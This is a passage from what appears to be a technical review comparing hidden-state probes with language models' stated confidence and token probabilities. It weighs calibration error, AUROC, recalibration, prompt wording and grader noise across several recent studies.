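The model's stated probabilities ranked its forecasts as well as a probe did, as measured by AUROC, but the probe had about half the calibration error (an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093). The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts given a probability of 0.75 came true 44% of the time, and those given 0.93 came true 70% of the time. Because the forecasts given 0.93 did come true more often, an increasing function fitted to past outcomes could lower both probabilities without changing the ranking. The researchers did not recalibrate the stated probabilities in this test. (In their mathematics test, recalibrated stated confidence had a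 lower ECE than the probe for a model trained to state its confidence.) The gap in ECE therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contained information that the stated probabilities lacked.

The stated probabilities were informative even without recalibration, with a Brier score of 0.190. About 37% of the model's forecasts were correct, so a constant probability of 0.37 would have given a worse score of about 0.23.

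The choice of probe also affected the ECE result. The researchers tried 756 combinations of three probe types, 36 layers and seven positions. They scored these on the same 3,020 forecasts they used for the main comparison, and choosing the best of so many combinations this way tends to overstate its performance. One type, the attention probe, discriminated well but was persistently overconfident. If they had chosen that type, the probe's lead in calibration would have been smaller or absent.

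The researchers also tested both signals on questions from news sources whose topics and format differed from the training questions. On Sky Sports questions, the probe's ECE rose to 0.064, while that of the stated probabilities hardly changed, at 0.089. On Al Jazeera questions, both rose, to 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for the stated probabilities. The probe remained better calibrated, but its ECE on Al Jazeera was three times as high as on familiar questions. The AUROC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.587 on Al Jazeera. The paper reports no AUROC for the probe there, so the drop may reflect questions that were harder for both methods.

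Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found a similar split between the metrics in judge models, which reason about two responses to a question and pick the better one. Developers use these verdicts to train and rank other models. The researchers tested eight judges built on open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, three of them fine-tuned for judging. Each judge stated its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from a middle layer at the last token, using 4,000 labeled verdicts and minimizing the Brier score.

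On new verdicts from the two collections used for training, the probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence for all eight judges. The researchers then tested it on two other collections. On JudgeBench, the probe again had the lower ECE for every judge, although the difference for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was less than 0.001. On RewardBench, stated confidence had the lower ECE for every judge.

Difficulty explains much of the reversal, because high confidence that hardly changes is well calibrated when the questions are easy. The fine-tuned judge based on Llama 8B was right on 84.4% of RewardBench and 54.9% of JudgeBench. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.007 on RewardBench, one of the best values in the study, and 0.263 on JudgeBench, the worst for any judge there. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the judge's average confidence on RewardBench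 was within 0.007 of 0.844. If it was overconfident throughout on JudgeBench, its average confidence there was about 0.81, only about 3 points lower, although its accuracy was about 30 points lower.

The probe, by contrast, was underconfident. On the kinds of comparison used for training, this judge was right about 60% of the time. A probe that had learned only that base rate would return 0.6 for every verdict and have an ECE of 0.24 on RewardBench, compared with 0.19 for the actual probe. Radharapu and colleagues describe their probes as conservative and argue that caution is useful where false confidence is harmful. That may be true, but a probe trained on hard cases will look cautious on easy ones whatever information is in the hidden states it reads.

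The published ranking results on JudgeBench give AUROC for seven of the judges. The probe scored higher than stated confidence for six of them, and its average was 0.616, compared with 0.604. With JudgeBench's 620 comparisons, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.6 is a little over 0.02, which is larger than five of the seven differences. The largest gain was for the ordinary Llama 8B judge, from 0.47 to 0.52. The probe also lowered that judge's ECE from 0.188 to 0.119, so the probe was considerably better calibrated than stated confidence even though it barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

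### Lower calibration error from a weaker signal

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's comparison is the clearest case of stated confidence having a lower ECE than a probe. They pre-registered their hypotheses and the results that would count for or against them. They used five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three on facts and three on mathematics, giving 30 combinations of model and question set. They also evaluated a third confidence signal, agreement among ten sampled answers.

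They had predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal, followed by the probe and then verbal confidence. The prediction would count as confirmed only if the difference in ECE between the best and worst signals was clearly above zero. The difference was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so the prediction was not confirmed.

That first test compared the signals on different questions because the researchers dropped verbal confidence wherever a model used fewer than three distinct values and dropped probes that failed validity checks. In a later rerun, these exclusions left 1,166 test questions from 12 combinations for verbal confidence and 2,400 from 24 combinations for the probe. Both signals had an ECE of 0.036.

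Comparing signals on different question sets can mislead even when neither signal contains information about individual answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of an easy set right and 20% of a hard set of the same size. A score that returns 0.8 for every easy question and 0.2 for every hard one has an AUROC of 0.80 and a resolution of 0.09 over both sets combined. Over either set alone, its AUROC is 0.5 and its resolution is 0. If one signal passes the checks on both sets and another passes on only one, the first can look far more informative for that reason alone. Question selection also affects ECE, because any rule that removes hard questions favors a signal that is overconfident on them.

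The comparison on 842 questions avoids this because all three signals were available for every question. Verbal confidence had a better ECE than the probe but lower resolution. Dividing resolution by the uncertainty term, 0.202, gives the share of the variance in outcomes that each signal accounts for, which was about 16% for verbal confidence, 25% for the probe and 31% for sampling agreement. Sampling agreement also had the best Brier score but the worst ECE. The ranking by ECE was the reverse of the ranking by Brier score, so choosing by ECE would have meant picking verbal confidence, which had the lowest resolution and the worst Brier score.

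The low ECE of verbal confidence depended on calibration, which the researchers did separately for each signal and each combination of model and question set. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 87% of responses. Calibrating separately for each question set can also add information to a score. For example, a constant score becomes 0.15 on a set where 15% of answers are correct and 0.5 on a set where half are, which gives it some resolution over the two sets combined.

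Across the test questions, the rank correlation between raw verbal confidence and raw probe scores was only 0.09. After calibration it was 0.83, which the researchers attributed mostly to differences in difficulty between the combinations. So some of the resolution of both signals probably came from the labels used in calibration.

The result also provides little evidence about probes for correctness, because this probe learned to predict whether sampled answers would agree. Ghosh and colleagues labeled a question "inconsistent" if its ten answers differed in meaning by more than the median for its combination. A model can give the same wrong answer ten times, and this probe would have learned to score such questions as consistent. It also had no access to the answer being tested. A probe trained on correctness, with access to the answer, might have had higher resolution. For most of the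 factual sets, a classifier that only counted words in the question predicted the consistency label about as well as the probe did.

### Where the probe also ranked answers better

Other direct comparisons do show that probes rank answers better than stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* repeated its forecasting test with two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers had not trained to forecast. They trained the probes on 11,835 forecasts and used another 2,960 for testing. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe had an ECE of 0.054 and an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.287 and 0.669 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.255 and 0.691 for stated confidence. In this test, the researchers chose the layer and type of probe using separate validation data.

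The probes read the models' reasoning up to the start of the final answer, but a model sometimes writes its answer or a probability before then. A probe could reconstruct the stated confidence from such a probability, which would make the probe a less independent signal. The researchers therefore repeated the AUROC comparison without these cases. For GLM-4.5-Air, they removed forecasts with a probability in the reasoning. In the remaining 1,747, the probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher than that of verbal confidence, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149.

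GLM-4.7-Flash had often drafted its answer early, and removing those cases left only 423 forecasts. On these, the probe's lead in ranking was 0.055, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111. The sample is too small to confirm or rule out a gain in ranking. The large gain in calibration on the full test set is better established for both models, although the comparison used stated confidence without recalibrating it.

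Across the three forecasting models, AUROC varied less for the probes than for stated confidence. Probe AUROC was between 0.756 and 0.783, while stated confidence reached 0.758 in the model trained to forecast and only 0.669 and 0.691 in the two GLM models. Forecasting training may have improved the stated probabilities until they ranked answers as well as the probe did. This comparison is only weak evidence for that effect, because the models also differ in size and design and the GLM prompts contained more relevant articles.

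*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared the two signals under more closely matched conditions than most studies do. It tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. After each answer, the model was prompted to give the probability that the answer was correct, replying with only a percentage. The probe read the hidden state at the end of that prompt, just before the model produced the number, so both signals were based on the same text. For each dataset, the probe was trained on roughly 1,000 labeled answers.

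Averaged over the models, the best probe's AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. Its ECE was lower by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18 respectively. The study chose each probe's layer by calibration error on validation data, so the gain in AUROC did not come from picking the layer with the highest AUROC.

The AUROC gains are more trustworthy than the ECE gains because the study sampled answers so that neither correct nor incorrect ones made up more than 65% of a test set. Suppose a model answers 85% of some questions correctly and always states 90% confidence. Its ECE on all the questions is 0.05, but it rises to 0.25 if sampling reduces the share of correct answers to 65%. A probe fitted to data with the same artificial base rate learns the new proportion, but the model is given no information about it. Removing correct answers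 at random doesn't change AUROC on average, because the distribution of scores among correct answers stays the same.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. A linear probe beat stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and the Brier score in every case, though it was trained on only one of the sets. On one of the other sets, which asked about people, places and other entities, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence.

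### The case that models know more than they say

The table lists the winner on each metric.

| Study | AUROC winner | ECE winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues (token probability) | Not reported; probe more accurate | Probe, judged from calibration plots |
| Mahaut and colleagues | Probe, by AUPRC | Not measured |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Tie | Probe |
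| Same study, GLM-4.7-Flash | Probe; unclear after leakage control | Probe |
| Same study, GLM-4.5-Air | Probe | Probe |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 842 questions | Not reported; probe has higher resolution | Verbal confidence |
| Radharapu and colleagues, JudgeBench | Near-tie, probe slightly ahead | Probe |
| Same study, RewardBench | Not reported | Verbal confidence |
| *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* | Probe | Probe |
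| Xi and colleagues | Probe | Probe |

The AUROC column provides the strongest evidence that stated confidence leaves out information a model has about whether its answer is right. A probe can be better calibrated just because its training labels teach it the base rate and the right scale, but its advantage in ranking answers can't be matched by rescaling the stated confidence. In GLM-4.5-Air, the five models of the distillation study and the two reasoning models of Xi and colleagues, the hidden states contained information that separated right answers from wrong ones, and some of it was missing from the stated confidence. In one of these studies, the probe and the stated confidence were based on the same prompt, and in another, the probe's advantage carried over to questions from datasets it had not trained on.

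Probes can outperform verbal confidence by a wide margin when the request for confidence is minimal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Their stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers at close to chance level, while probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

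*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted one linear probe to predict Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy and another to predict its stated confidence. On test data, the probes explained 55% and 85% of the variance, respectively. Their weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, so moving a hidden state along one probe's direction hardly changes the other probe's output. Such a model could represent its chance of being right without its stated confidence reflecting that information. The evidence is only suggestive, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

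These comparisons support the claim only for particular prompts. A model that states 95% confidence for most answers under one prompt may give more varied confidence levels under another, and none of these studies shows that its prompt elicited all the confidence information the model could express. The probes also learned a direction from about 1,000 to 12,000 labeled examples, while the models had no labeled examples to help them choose their confidence levels.

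It is also unclear what the extra information is about. Xi and colleagues found that their probe was much worse at telling right from wrong answers to the same question than across questions, so much of its AUROC reflected which questions the model could answer. A probe can also detect an error in the context without predicting whether the answer will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic, and probes detected it with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model tested, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. They had learned to detect the planted error, so a probe trained to predict wrong answers might have done better.

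## Experiments that vary how verbal confidence is elicited and rescaled

Some of the shortfall in verbal confidence comes from how researchers measure it. Recalibrating it on labeled answers removes most of its calibration error but doesn't improve how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Changing the question put to the model can affect this separation as well as calibration, although the improvements so far have been small.

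### Recalibration on labeled answers

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues recalibrated verbal confidence as a check on their answer-or-pass experiments. They gave four models 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions. In a separate prompt, they showed each model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it for one of ten confidence labels. They used another 1,000 questions to fit an isotonic regression that predicts correctness from these labels.

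They compared verbal confidence with a token probability, not with a probe. If a model answers "3", this score is the probability it gave to "3" among the four option numbers. The researchers adjusted it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score z for each option by a constant T before converting the scores to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

A value of T above 1 pulls the four probabilities closer together. The researchers chose the T that minimized ECE on the second set of questions. This value was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Gemma 3 27B.

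| Model | Verbal ECE, raw | Verbal ECE, recalibrated | Token ECE, raw | Token ECE, rescaled | Verbal AUROC | Token AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

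For the same set of answers, which score is better calibrated depends on which scores are rescaled. When both are raw, verbal confidence has the lower ECE in three of the four models. When only token probability is rescaled, which is the comparison the paper emphasizes, token probability has the lower ECE in all four. When both are rescaled, verbal confidence has the lower ECE in all four, though it is rescaled with isotonic regression, which is more flexible than the one-parameter temperature scaling used for token probability. Token probability has the higher AUROC in every model, by 0.10 to 0.20.

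GPT-4o's recalibrated confidence has almost no calibration error, but it contains very little information about which answers are correct. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. Suppose it had used only two labels, giving the higher one to 92% of its correct answers and 83% of its incorrect ones. Its AUROC would be 0.545, and a perfect recalibration would turn the two labels into probabilities of 0.66 and 0.45. These probabilities would account for about 2% of the variance in correctness.

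Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence when a question has four options, though not when it has two. The paper assumes that scaling never changes the ranking, so it gives one AUROC for token probability before and after scaling. Suppose a model gives the options of one question 73%, 26.98%, 0.01% and 0.01%, and those of another 75%, 8.33%, 8.33% and 8.33%. The top answer to the second question has the higher confidence before scaling, but at a temperature of T = 4 the top probabilities become about 50% and 37%, which reverses the order. Some of token probability's lead in AUROC could therefore come from the labeled questions used to choose T.

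Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also trained a probe for correctness on Gemma's hidden states just before the answer. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.53 for verbal confidence and 0.62 for token probability. Verbal confidence scored low partly because of the questions. In the trivia experiments of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, the same model's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 with the same ten labels.

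### One mapping for several datasets

A mapping from stated confidence to accuracy can be accurate on average but inaccurate for every kind of question it covers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores as a way to choose between a human's answer and a model's. Their 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and covered subjects such as deceptive model behavior and unsafe plans by AI agents. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. Agreement among three human raters, used as a confidence score for the human answer, had an AUROC of 0.64.

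The researchers fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on training questions. Both methods lowered ECE on the pooled test questions, but ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

Suppose a model states 90% for every answer and gets 85% right in one dataset and 45% in another of the same size. A mapping fitted to both datasets turns 90% into 65%. The pooled ECE is then zero, but the ECE within each dataset is 0.20. Accuracy varied widely across the study's datasets; Qwen3.5 9B, an open model, got 8% right on one and 77% on another. Binning noise may explain part of the remaining error, since some datasets had only a few dozen to a hundred test questions.

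Rescaling also did little to help choose between a human's answer and a model's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling method and human-model pairing. Even with the selection rule that did best on the test questions, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had one would have added more than ten points.

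They also applied Platt scaling to their linear probe, which read Qwen's hidden states. Using the probe's output to choose between Qwen and the human raters did better than either alone on two of the seven datasets where the probe supplied scores. The AUROCs for stated confidence come from Sonnet and Gemini, so they can't be compared directly with the probe.

Recalibrating on a few hundred to a thousand labeled answers can remove most of a gap in ECE, provided the later questions resemble the labeled ones. This probably applies to many of the gaps in the direct comparisons. For example, recalibrating GLM-4.7-Flash's stated confidence would very likely have brought its ECE much closer to the probe's, but the gap in AUROC would have stayed about the same.

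### Three formats, three rankings

A gap in AUROC can close only if the stated confidence values change or researchers change how finely they read them. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for an incorrect one and 0 for a pass.

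If the three formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum rank correlation for treating the formats as one measure. The correlations were 0.13 between integers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing decisions, and −0.07 between integers and passing decisions.

Most of the integers were 90 or above, which leaves few differences to rank and can only push a correlation toward zero. This crowding therefore doesn't explain why one correlation was negative, with a 95% interval from −0.111 to −0.030.

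The decisions to pass also conflict more directly with the integers. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, if it answers, so it should answer whenever p is above 2/3. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time on questions for which they stated 90 or more. Either the stated number was not the confidence they used to decide, or they failed to apply the scoring rule.

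*Calibration Is Not Enough* reached a more reassuring conclusion after testing ten confidence methods, including verbal confidence and probes, on 11 models with at least 7 billion parameters. It found most of the methods robust to changes in the prompt. The two results are compatible because the study measures robustness by how far a score, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves when the prompt changes but the answer's meaning does not. A model that outputs 95% confidence under every prompt is perfectly robust by this measure. Shifts between 90% and 95% also barely lower measured robustness, even if they reorder most of the answers.

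### Saturated confidence in small models

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions, with a one-line instruction to state a percentage after the answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher, and two models never stated a value below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

Cacioli classified all seven models' confidence as invalid and argued that no rescaling can recover distinctions that are missing from a model's stated confidence. The argument is correct, but the classification is stricter than necessary because the test counts every value of 50 or more as high confidence. A model that gave 99 for all its correct answers and 60 for all its incorrect ones would fail the test despite having an AUROC of 1.

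Results were worse when the prompt asked for labels instead of percentages. Five of the models had answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly under the percentage prompt, but answered fewer than 5% correctly under the label prompt. The other two mostly gave replies that the software could not parse. The likely cause is that the instruction asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct before the model had given an answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used the same ten labels without this problem, in a separate prompt that displayed the answer.

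Averaged over the seven models, stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.50 with how easy each question was. Cacioli takes this as evidence that the models hold information that is lost when they state their confidence. But the average is computed entirely from stated values, so those values must contain at least some of the information. Averaging across models may simply make it easier to detect.

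### How clustering lowers AUROC

Suppose a model gives four correct and four incorrect answers, and that some finer internal score would rank them as follows:

- Correct answers: 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.86.
- Incorrect answers: 0.94, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.70.

The correct answer has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so AUROC is 0.81. Suppose the model instead states 95% for every answer scored above 0.80 and 70% for the last answer. The correct answer still has the higher score in the four pairs that include the 70% answer. The other 12 pairs are ties, which count as half each, so AUROC falls to (4 + 6)/16, or 0.625.

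Before the clustering, the correct answer had won 9 of those 12 pairs, or 75%. In general, if a share t of all pairs becomes tied and the correct answer would have won a share w of them, clustering lowers AUROC by

t × (w − ½).

Here that is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Clustering does not reduce discrimination if the finer score would have ranked the tied pairs no better than chance.

Extreme clustering also limits the AUROC that verbal confidence can reach. Suppose 65% of a model's answers are correct and 97% of all its answers share a single stated confidence value. In the best case, the remaining 3% are all incorrect and have lower confidence. They make up 3/35 of the incorrect answers, so when each correct answer is paired with each incorrect one, the correct answer has higher confidence in about 8.6% of pairs and ties in the rest. The AUROC is then 0.54. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70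 would score higher no matter how much the model's hidden states had influenced its stated confidence.

### Reading the probabilities behind the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues undid most of Qwen3-32B's clustering by using the probabilities of the digits it could have written. Their method replaces the stated number with an expected value:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d).

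Suppose a model writes "95" for two answers. The tens digit is 9 with probability 0.99 and 8 with probability 0.01 for the first answer, and 9 with probability 0.80 and 8 with probability 0.20 for the second. For both, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Weighting each digit's value by its probability gives 89.9 and 88 for the tens digits and 4.5 for each units digit, so the scores are 94.4 and 92.5. If the first answer is correct and the second is not, this pair now adds a full point to the AUROC count instead of the half point for a tie.

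The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the probabilities for the units digit depend on which tens digit the model has written. Accounting for this would mean running the model again for each possible tens digit.

On their sentiment dataset, the method increased the number of distinct confidence values from Qwen from eight to 630. This helps users who need to set a threshold. They could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting the least confident 28.1% of classifications, compared with 39.7% using the stated numbers. However, AUROC over four datasets rose by only 0.009, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

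By the formula above, if 40% of pairs had been tied, a gain of 0.009 would mean that the digit probabilities put the correct answer first in about 52% of the tied pairs. This estimate is rough because the method can also reorder pairs that were not tied. The digit probabilities therefore did not contain most of the information missing from these models' verbal confidence.

Asking Qwen for its two best guesses, with a probability for each, helped more, raising AUROC from 0.661 to 0.689 and lowering ECE to 0.202. The stated values were just as clustered as before, with 93% among the five most common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved similarly, with AUROC rising from 0.691 to 0.710 and ECE falling from 0.184 to 0.131. Having to name an alternative may have made the models' confidence depend more on how plausible that alternative was.

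Clustering can also determine whether verbal confidence scores higher than token probability on the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. With straight lines between the available thresholds, Qwen's verbal confidence scored 0.758, compared with 0.723 for token probability. When Merdjanovska and colleagues counted only thresholds that a user could set, verbal confidence scored 0.713, while token probability still scored 0.723.

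### The prompt behind a token probability

Token probability, the competing measure in several of these comparisons, depends just as much on how it is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from four datasets, for a total of 20 model-dataset combinations. In a single reply, each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the guess when they computed its token probability.

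The researchers scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which kept long answers from scoring lower. In one version, they computed these probabilities given only the question. In another, they used the full prompt that the model had originally answered, which asked for a guess and a probability.

The switch reversed the sign of the ECE gap between verbal confidence and token probability in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only reversals where the 95% intervals on both sides excluded zero. On average it moved the gap by 0.287, which is about the size of the gap with the bare question (0.304). It also reversed the AUROC gap in 8 combinations. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt, compared with 0.702 for verbal confidence. Verbal confidence therefore looks clearly better or somewhat worse than token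 probability depending on which prompt is used to measure token probability, and many papers don't report that choice.

The reversals in ECE follow from the level of the scores. The mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. Low scores are close to a model's accuracy when it gets most questions wrong, and high scores are close when it gets most of them right. In every combination with accuracy below 50%, token probability was better calibrated after the bare question. In 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, it was better calibrated after the full prompt.

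The prompt must have changed how the answers were ranked, because a change of level can't explain the rise in AUROC. Most of the change came from an instruction to give just a short guess, which didn't mention confidence. Verbal confidence led by 0.153 in AUROC when the prompt contained only the question, trailed by 0.019 when that instruction was added, and trailed by 0.055 with the full prompt. Two studies could therefore both use a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence and still disagree about which signal ranks answers better.

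The study tested no probes, but its result is relevant to them because a model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, and both depend on the preceding text. A probe applied to "Idaho" after a bare question receives different hidden states from one applied to it after a request for confidence. Comparisons of probes with verbal confidence should therefore report the full prompt used for each signal. But researchers fit a probe to hidden states from whichever prompt they use, so the fitting may compensate for prompt effects that remain in token probabilities, which aren't fitted. The study doesn't show that a probe's lead over verbal confidence would reverse.

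Its main experiment also left verbal confidence unchanged, so it doesn't show how much a better prompt would improve verbal confidence. The effect was much weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the AUROC gap moved by only 0.043 on average and never reversed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the AUROC gaps they found are probably less affected.

A side experiment varied how verbal confidence was elicited by inserting an answer into the model's reply and letting the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of the correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114. Across the datasets, replacing a plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056. Verbal confidence can therefore change more with how an answer is written than with whether it is right.

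### Raw scores in deployment

Raw scores still matter, because a signal that needs labels or a carefully chosen prompt is less useful in deployment than one that works without them. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question and reads "95%" has no list of past answers to use to correct that number. The raw ECE of 0.266 for GPT-4o's verbal confidence is therefore more relevant to that reader than the recalibrated 0.001.

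Finding the right prompt can also be hard. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told their models to pass whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The wording they used for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which passed on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma pass most often at a threshold of 100%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that a calibration mapping for token probability fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another, so labeling answers once may not be enough if the prompt changes.

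This argument counts against using verbal confidence without rescaling, but it doesn't favor probes, because a probe can't produce any score until it has been trained on labeled answers. A probe also requires access to hidden states, which the companies behind many of the most widely used models don't provide. Without labeled answers, the realistic choice is between verbal confidence and token probability. With a thousand labeled answers, a developer can fit a mapping for ten confidence labels fairly precisely, but training a probe means setting several thousand weights from the same data.

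Comparing raw verbal confidence with a trained probe helps evaluate the confidence that users see today. For a developer deciding whether to build a probe, the useful baseline is verbal confidence elicited with the best available prompt and recalibrated on the labels that would otherwise train the probe.

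## Experiments that vary the probe's labels, layer and test data

A probe's developer has to decide how many answers to label, who grades them, which hidden states to use as input and what kinds of questions the probe should handle. These decisions can change the probe's AUROC or ECE by as much as the gaps between probes and verbal confidence in the direct comparisons. Some change only one of the two metrics.

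### How many labels a probe needs

A probe can learn to rank answers with a few hundred labels. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 19 summaries of a model's internal state, including hidden states, attention patterns and token probabilities. They used five open models and seven datasets. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC improved little after the first 128 to 256 labeled answers.

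Good calibration is harder to get. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes on post-answer hidden states had an average ECE of 0.245 with 25 labeled answers and 0.167 with 500. Even 0.167 is poor for these test sets, because between 35% and 65% of the answers in each were correct, so a constant output of 50% would have an ECE of at most 0.15. The probes beat stated confidence on ECE largely because stated confidence was so poorly calibrated, with an average ECE between 0.27 and 0.35 depending on the subject.

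Overfitting probably explains much of the probes' calibration error. When the study trained on 600 answers per subject, logistic regression had an ECE of 0.10 on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.22 on mathematics. A small neural network with one hidden layer had ECEs of 0.33, 0.45 and 0.48. The study gives no AUROC for the networks. In tests by Srey and colleagues, adding a hidden layer made little difference to the AUROC of probes on hidden states, so a more flexible probe may rank answers about as well but give much worse probabilities.

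The rule for stopping training also matters. Srey and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final hidden state and stopped when its AUROC on validation data no longer improved, but AUROC does not depend on the scale of the probabilities. Averaged over models and datasets, the probe had a good AUROC, 0.82, but an ECE of 0.22. With their test sets of about 200 answers, binning noise alone would produce an ECE below 0.09.

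The problem is clearest for a probe with a single input number. Its AUROC depends only on the sign of its weight, so AUROC can't improve once the sign is right, and training may end long before the outputs reach the right level. The study's eight probes of this kind all had ECEs between 0.28 and 0.33, although two parameters should be easy to fit with several hundred labels. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* instead kept the version of each probe with the lowest validation loss, which depends on how accurate the probabilities are as well as how well they rank the examples. This may be one reason its main probe had an ECE of only 0.044.

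### Who grades the answers

Researchers usually grade large sets of answers automatically, using string matching, a similarity score or another language model as a judge. Srey and colleagues compared three automatic graders with a human on 100 answers from each of three datasets. On science questions from SciQ, the human agreed with the judge model on 94% of answers, with AlignScore (a learned measure of factual consistency) on 60%, and with a word-overlap score on 55%. On PopQA, which asks about people, places and other entities, all three graders agreed with the human on at least 95% of answers.

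Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5. Suppose a share α of the answers labeled correct are really wrong, a share β of those labeled incorrect are really right, and the errors are unrelated to the confidence score. Then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If α and β are both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 for the probe appears as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 0.70 for verbal confidence appears as 0.66, so the probe's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

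Grading errors can favor the probe on ECE. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and always states 90% confidence, but string matching accepts only 60% because it rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. Stated confidence then has an ECE of 0.30. A probe trained on the same labels learns to output about 0.6 and looks well calibrated, though it has learned only how strict the grader is. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* graded factual questions by exact match with a list of accepted answers, so some of the probe's 0.17 advantage in ECE on those questions could have come from correct answers being marked wrong.

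A probe can also learn a grader's systematic mistakes. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes with one grader's labels and tested them with another's. They measured performance with the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on the average correctness of the remaining answers as answers are rejected, starting with the least confident. PRR is the improvement in this average over random rejection, divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would give. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one worse than random scores below 0. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores.

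On biomedical questions with long answers, a probe trained on GPT-5's grades had a PRR of 0.69 when GPT-5 also graded the test answers, but −0.08 when AlignScore graded them. The two graders' scores differed so much that learning to predict one did not help predict the other. One difference was length, as AlignScore gave low scores when the model replied with only a yes or no, which it sometimes did. The graders agreed better on short answers, where switching from GPT-5 to AlignScore lowered the same probe's PRR only from 0.86 to 0.66.

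An ordinary model has had no chance to learn the grader's labeling habits before stating its confidence. If a probe's lead over verbal confidence persists when a different grader labels the test answers, that is better evidence that the probe detects correctness.

### Layer, position and pooling

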